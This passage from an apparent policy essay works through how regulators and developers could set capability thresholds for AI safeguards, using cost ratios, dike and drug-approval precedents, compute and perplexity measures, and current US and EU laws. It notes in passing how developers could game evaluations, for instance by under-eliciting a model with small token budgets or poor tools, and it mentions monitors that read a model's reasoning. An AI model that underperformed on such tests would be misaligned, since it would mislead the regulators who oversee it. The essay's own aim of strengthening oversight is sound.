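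A regulator can instead prescribe the trigger. It can use the social cost ratio, but it usually knows less than the company about the company's models. At a ratio of 99, the lowest expected loss is about 2.67 times the early cost, multiplied by the standard deviation of the forecast. The company that pays for 5 per cent of the harm causes an expected loss of 115 months of early cost, so a regulator with the right ratio would do better even if its forecast had a standard deviation of 43 points, nearly four times the company's. If liability already made the company pay for half of the harm, the regulator's standard deviation would have to be below 12.1 points to do better, barely above the company's. A mandated trigger is therefore most valuable for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

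If a regulator prescribed only the cost ratio and left the forecast to the company, the company could delay the trigger by forecasting that danger begins at a higher capability level. Koessler and colleagues warn of the same problem with risk thresholds, which give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. The regulator would need its own forecasters, or independent ones, to check the company's work.

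### Dikes and medicines

After the North Sea flood of February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, Dutch engineers had to decide how high to build their dikes, an unusually clear case of errors with unequal consequences. The mathematician David van Dantzig analysed this choice in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). A higher dike costs more to build but allows fewer floods. Let k be the cost of one more metre, V the loss in a flood, p the yearly probability of a flood, and δ the interest rate, adjusted for economic growth. Tide records suggested that p falls exponentially with dike height, at a rate α of about 2.6 per metre, so each extra metre makes a flood about 13 times less likely.

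Another metre is like a loan that costs δ × k a year in interest. At the margin, it reduces the expected yearly loss at a rate of α × p × V. The best height is where the two are equal, so the best flood probability is

p = δk / (αV)

If the potential loss doubles, the acceptable probability halves, but the dike needs to be only 27 centimetres higher. Even a tenfold error in estimating the loss changes the height by less than a metre. With a normally distributed forecast, the safety margin for an AI model also grows much more slowly than the cost ratio.

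Later calculations for the government's Delta Commission put the optimal flood probability for central Holland at about 1 in 125,000 a year. The commission chose a design water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, expecting the dikes to withstand somewhat more than that. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the tide records, so the Dutch also had to make an assumption about the probability of extreme water levels. But they had decades of measurements from the same slowly changing sea, and dikes are well understood. AI developers have no comparable record, and the models they are trying to control improve every few months.

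Medicine offers a precedent for setting a threshold according to what is at stake. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) examined the convention that a clinical trial should have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a drug that does not work. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects against the deaths and disability caused by rejecting an effective one. They found the convention much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, where the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. It was somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, where the best limit was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

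These percentages are the rates at which useless drugs would pass, not the probabilities that approved drugs are useless, so the formula (1 − p)/p does not convert them into cost ratios. An AI regulator could still take the same approach, requiring an early trigger for filters on hacking requests, which impose little burden, and a later one for a restriction that keeps medical researchers from using a model. But it would not have comparable evidence, because a drug trial measures the outcome that matters in the kind of patient who will take the drug, whereas no developer can run a trial to see how many attacks its model causes. Patients can also weigh a drug's risks for themselves, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack do not get to decide whether to use the model.

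### Fixed limits and the question of consent

Some regulators set a maximum risk without comparing costs case by case. Koessler and colleagues report that, under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

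A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers can't check the aviation figure by watching a single aircraft. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail in one hour out of a thousand, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But three AI filters that each miss one attack in a thousand could together miss far more than one in a billion, because attackers look for a request that gets past all three and share it when they find one.

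A fixed limit still implies a cost ratio. In the invented example, a model past the danger level adds 1 per cent a year to the probability of a trillion-dollar attack. A regulator that allowed an added probability of 1 in 10,000 would have to keep the chance that danger has begun below 1 per cent. That gives a trigger of 33.1, the same as the quantile rule gives with a cost ratio of 99. A limit of 1 in a million would give a trigger of 16.9, which corresponds to a ratio of 9,999. If engineers later made the safeguards ten times cheaper, the quantile rule would lower the trigger, but the fixed limit would leave it unchanged.

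A fixed limit on risk treats every company alike, and none can escape it by pointing to lost revenue. Koessler and colleagues add that choosing the limit in advance prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But a fixed limit can require enormous spending for a tiny gain in safety, or excuse a company from a cheap precaution because its risk is already below the limit. The limit also has to apply to a risk that experts can estimate. A quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak below 1 in 10,000, and another quarter put it far above that. If a regulator set the limit at 1 in 10,000, whether society already exceeded it would depend on which forecasters the regulator asked.

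A regulator's limit for each developer also has to account for the number of developers. If ten developers each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and the risks are independent, together they add about 1 in 1,000. To keep the total below that, the regulator would have to lower the developers' individual limits.

Weighing total gains against total losses is also open to a moral objection, because the totals don't reflect who gains and who loses, and the people exposed to a risk never agreed to the trade. A developer's shareholders and customers gain from an early release, while somebody who has never used AI may lose their savings or their life. Economists sometimes answer that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nobody can compensate the dead, and developers seldom have to compensate the other people who are harmed.

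The objection is a good reason to limit the risk that any one person has to bear, but it doesn't show that regulators can ignore costs. A fixed limit above zero still exposes people to risk without their agreement, and patients who wait longer for a treatment because of a restriction didn't agree to that either. Public consultation can give both groups some influence over the limit, and Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as an example. They also note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near particularly vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons.

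British safety law combines the two methods. Between its upper and lower limits for nuclear risk, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a rockfall. The test sets no single ratio of cost to benefit, but the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, points to ratios from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks. At a ratio of 10, an operator has to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm.

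For a capability threshold, the factor multiplies the late cost. A factor of 2 would raise a social ratio of 99 to 198 and lower the trigger from 33.1 to 30.2, and a factor of 10 would lower the trigger to 24.3. A regulator could justify such a factor on the grounds that the people exposed did not agree to the risk. If the regulator has already included uncertainty about the harm in the average late cost, it should not also use the factor to allow for that uncertainty.

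The Netherlands has used a different combination since 2017. Its standards are meant to keep the yearly risk of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone living behind the main dikes, and they are stricter where a cost calculation or the risk of many deaths at once justifies it. This combination seems the better model for AI. The ceiling addresses the objection about consent, and under the cost calculation developers must still take cheap precautions when the risk is already below the ceiling. Because estimates of AI risk are so poor, the regulator would have to translate the ceiling into capability thresholds and enforce those.

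### Finding a measure that outsiders can check

A company can base its own threshold on any test it trusts, but a legal threshold needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it and works even when a company would prefer a different result. The easiest measure to check is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26. A developer can predict the figure before training begins, and an auditor can compare it with records of the chips used.

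Compute is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a model just under a fixed limit would after two years be as capable as one that had once needed nine times as much. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If his figure includes all the training that California's SB 53 counts, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

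Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as an initial filter, to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. At this stage, missing a dangerous model costs far more than assessing a safe one. Suppose that a full assessment costs $1 million, and that overlooking a dangerous model for three months costs $1.25 billion, three times the hypothetical cost of acting late. The regulator should then assess any model with more than a 0.08 per cent chance of being dangerous. A compute threshold that misses frontier models is therefore much too high. The EU's lower threshold is safer in this respect, and the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate models below it.

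Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold, measured in a common way, with companies free to set stricter thresholds of their own. They argue that developers can now choose weak or unverifiable triggers while claiming to have made the same kind of commitment as their rivals, which puts pressure on those rivals to do the same. In cybersecurity, for instance, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google's on the harm it would add, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive companies into a race to the bottom, although he thinks good examples can counteract it.

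A company that wants to stay below the floor on a shared test has an incentive to get less out of its model by using a small token budget, poor tools or few attempts. The rule would have to specify all three, and outsiders would have to run or watch the test. Tests also become less useful as models master them. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing the normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it, instead of using a fixed test. This method adapts to better models, but a regulator who kept updating the trend could miss a gradual acceleration.

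### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that does not depend on any list of dangerous tasks. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. He argued that the methods developers use to build particular skills mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a vast body of text. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

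He expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they would be. If the logarithm is natural, a model in that range gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 50 per cent. A limit based on that range would be a precaution against capabilities nobody has thought to test for. The limit could also change over time; OpenAI's leaders suggested that limits on superintelligence might loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

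Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But it does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. He objected that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

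OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, another form of the same measure, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch's index, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same scores on this measure, although they appeared almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have blocked few of OpenAI's releases in that period, even though its models learned to carry out long tasks by themselves.

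A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. On the invented index, a cap imposed ten points before the danger level would give people about 19 months to prepare instead of ten months. Ivanov is unsure the result would carry over, especially if a cap left developers with no other way to improve their models.

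Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token lower. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.58. Only the second would appear to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference. Auditors would still need a common set of texts that no developer had trained on, and access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning.

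The quantile rule is also difficult to apply because it requires a forecast of where danger begins on the perplexity scale, and Pachocki does not claim to have one. Perplexity would therefore serve better as an early filter than as the trigger for a particular safeguard. It reflects training improvements that compute misses, and it is available before the model is finished. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thought it a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards the finished model needs.

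### What American laws and bills require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers set their own capability thresholds. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than AI models, which is a limited version of the marginal-risk test. The law does not specify how likely the harm must be before a developer has to act, or how to weigh it against the cost of acting. The maximum penalty for a violation is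 $1 million, about a day and a half of the early cost in the invented example.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to Anterola and colleagues, uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the number of victims at 100 and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. A court would probably have had to consider the benefits of a release and the cost of precautions to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's, so New York also leaves the threshold to the developer. The EU does require an appropriate safety margin, but it too lets companies choose the size.

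*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It describes no rule in any of the bills for weighing the losses from delaying a model against the harm the model could do.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the threshold | Rule for weighing costs |
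|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Each large developer | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Each large developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Pending | In effect developers, with independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standard | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government, through safety standards | None reported |

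The regulator might weigh costs even if Congress did not mention them, because presidents since 1981 have required most federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. It would then need a social cost ratio, or an equivalent, and could invite the public to comment on it. An agency that decided model by model, as under the MONITOR Act, could more easily leave the ratio unstated.

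The burden of proof also implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. If the government may block a model only after proving that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the law treats blocking a safe model and releasing a dangerous one as equally costly. If a developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1 per cent, the law treats releasing a dangerous model as 99 times as costly as blocking a safe one. The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer by requiring approval before release. According to The Next Web, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would have put the burden on the government, which would have had to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already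 was.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change what companies pay. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although an attack by a human user is a different case. It would also let the government require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Slower growth would reduce the growth correction in every trigger and leave more time for tests. But most of the bill's measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would begin only after 18 months. Models on the invented index would gain 18 points in that time, which is almost the whole safety margin at a cost ratio of 19.
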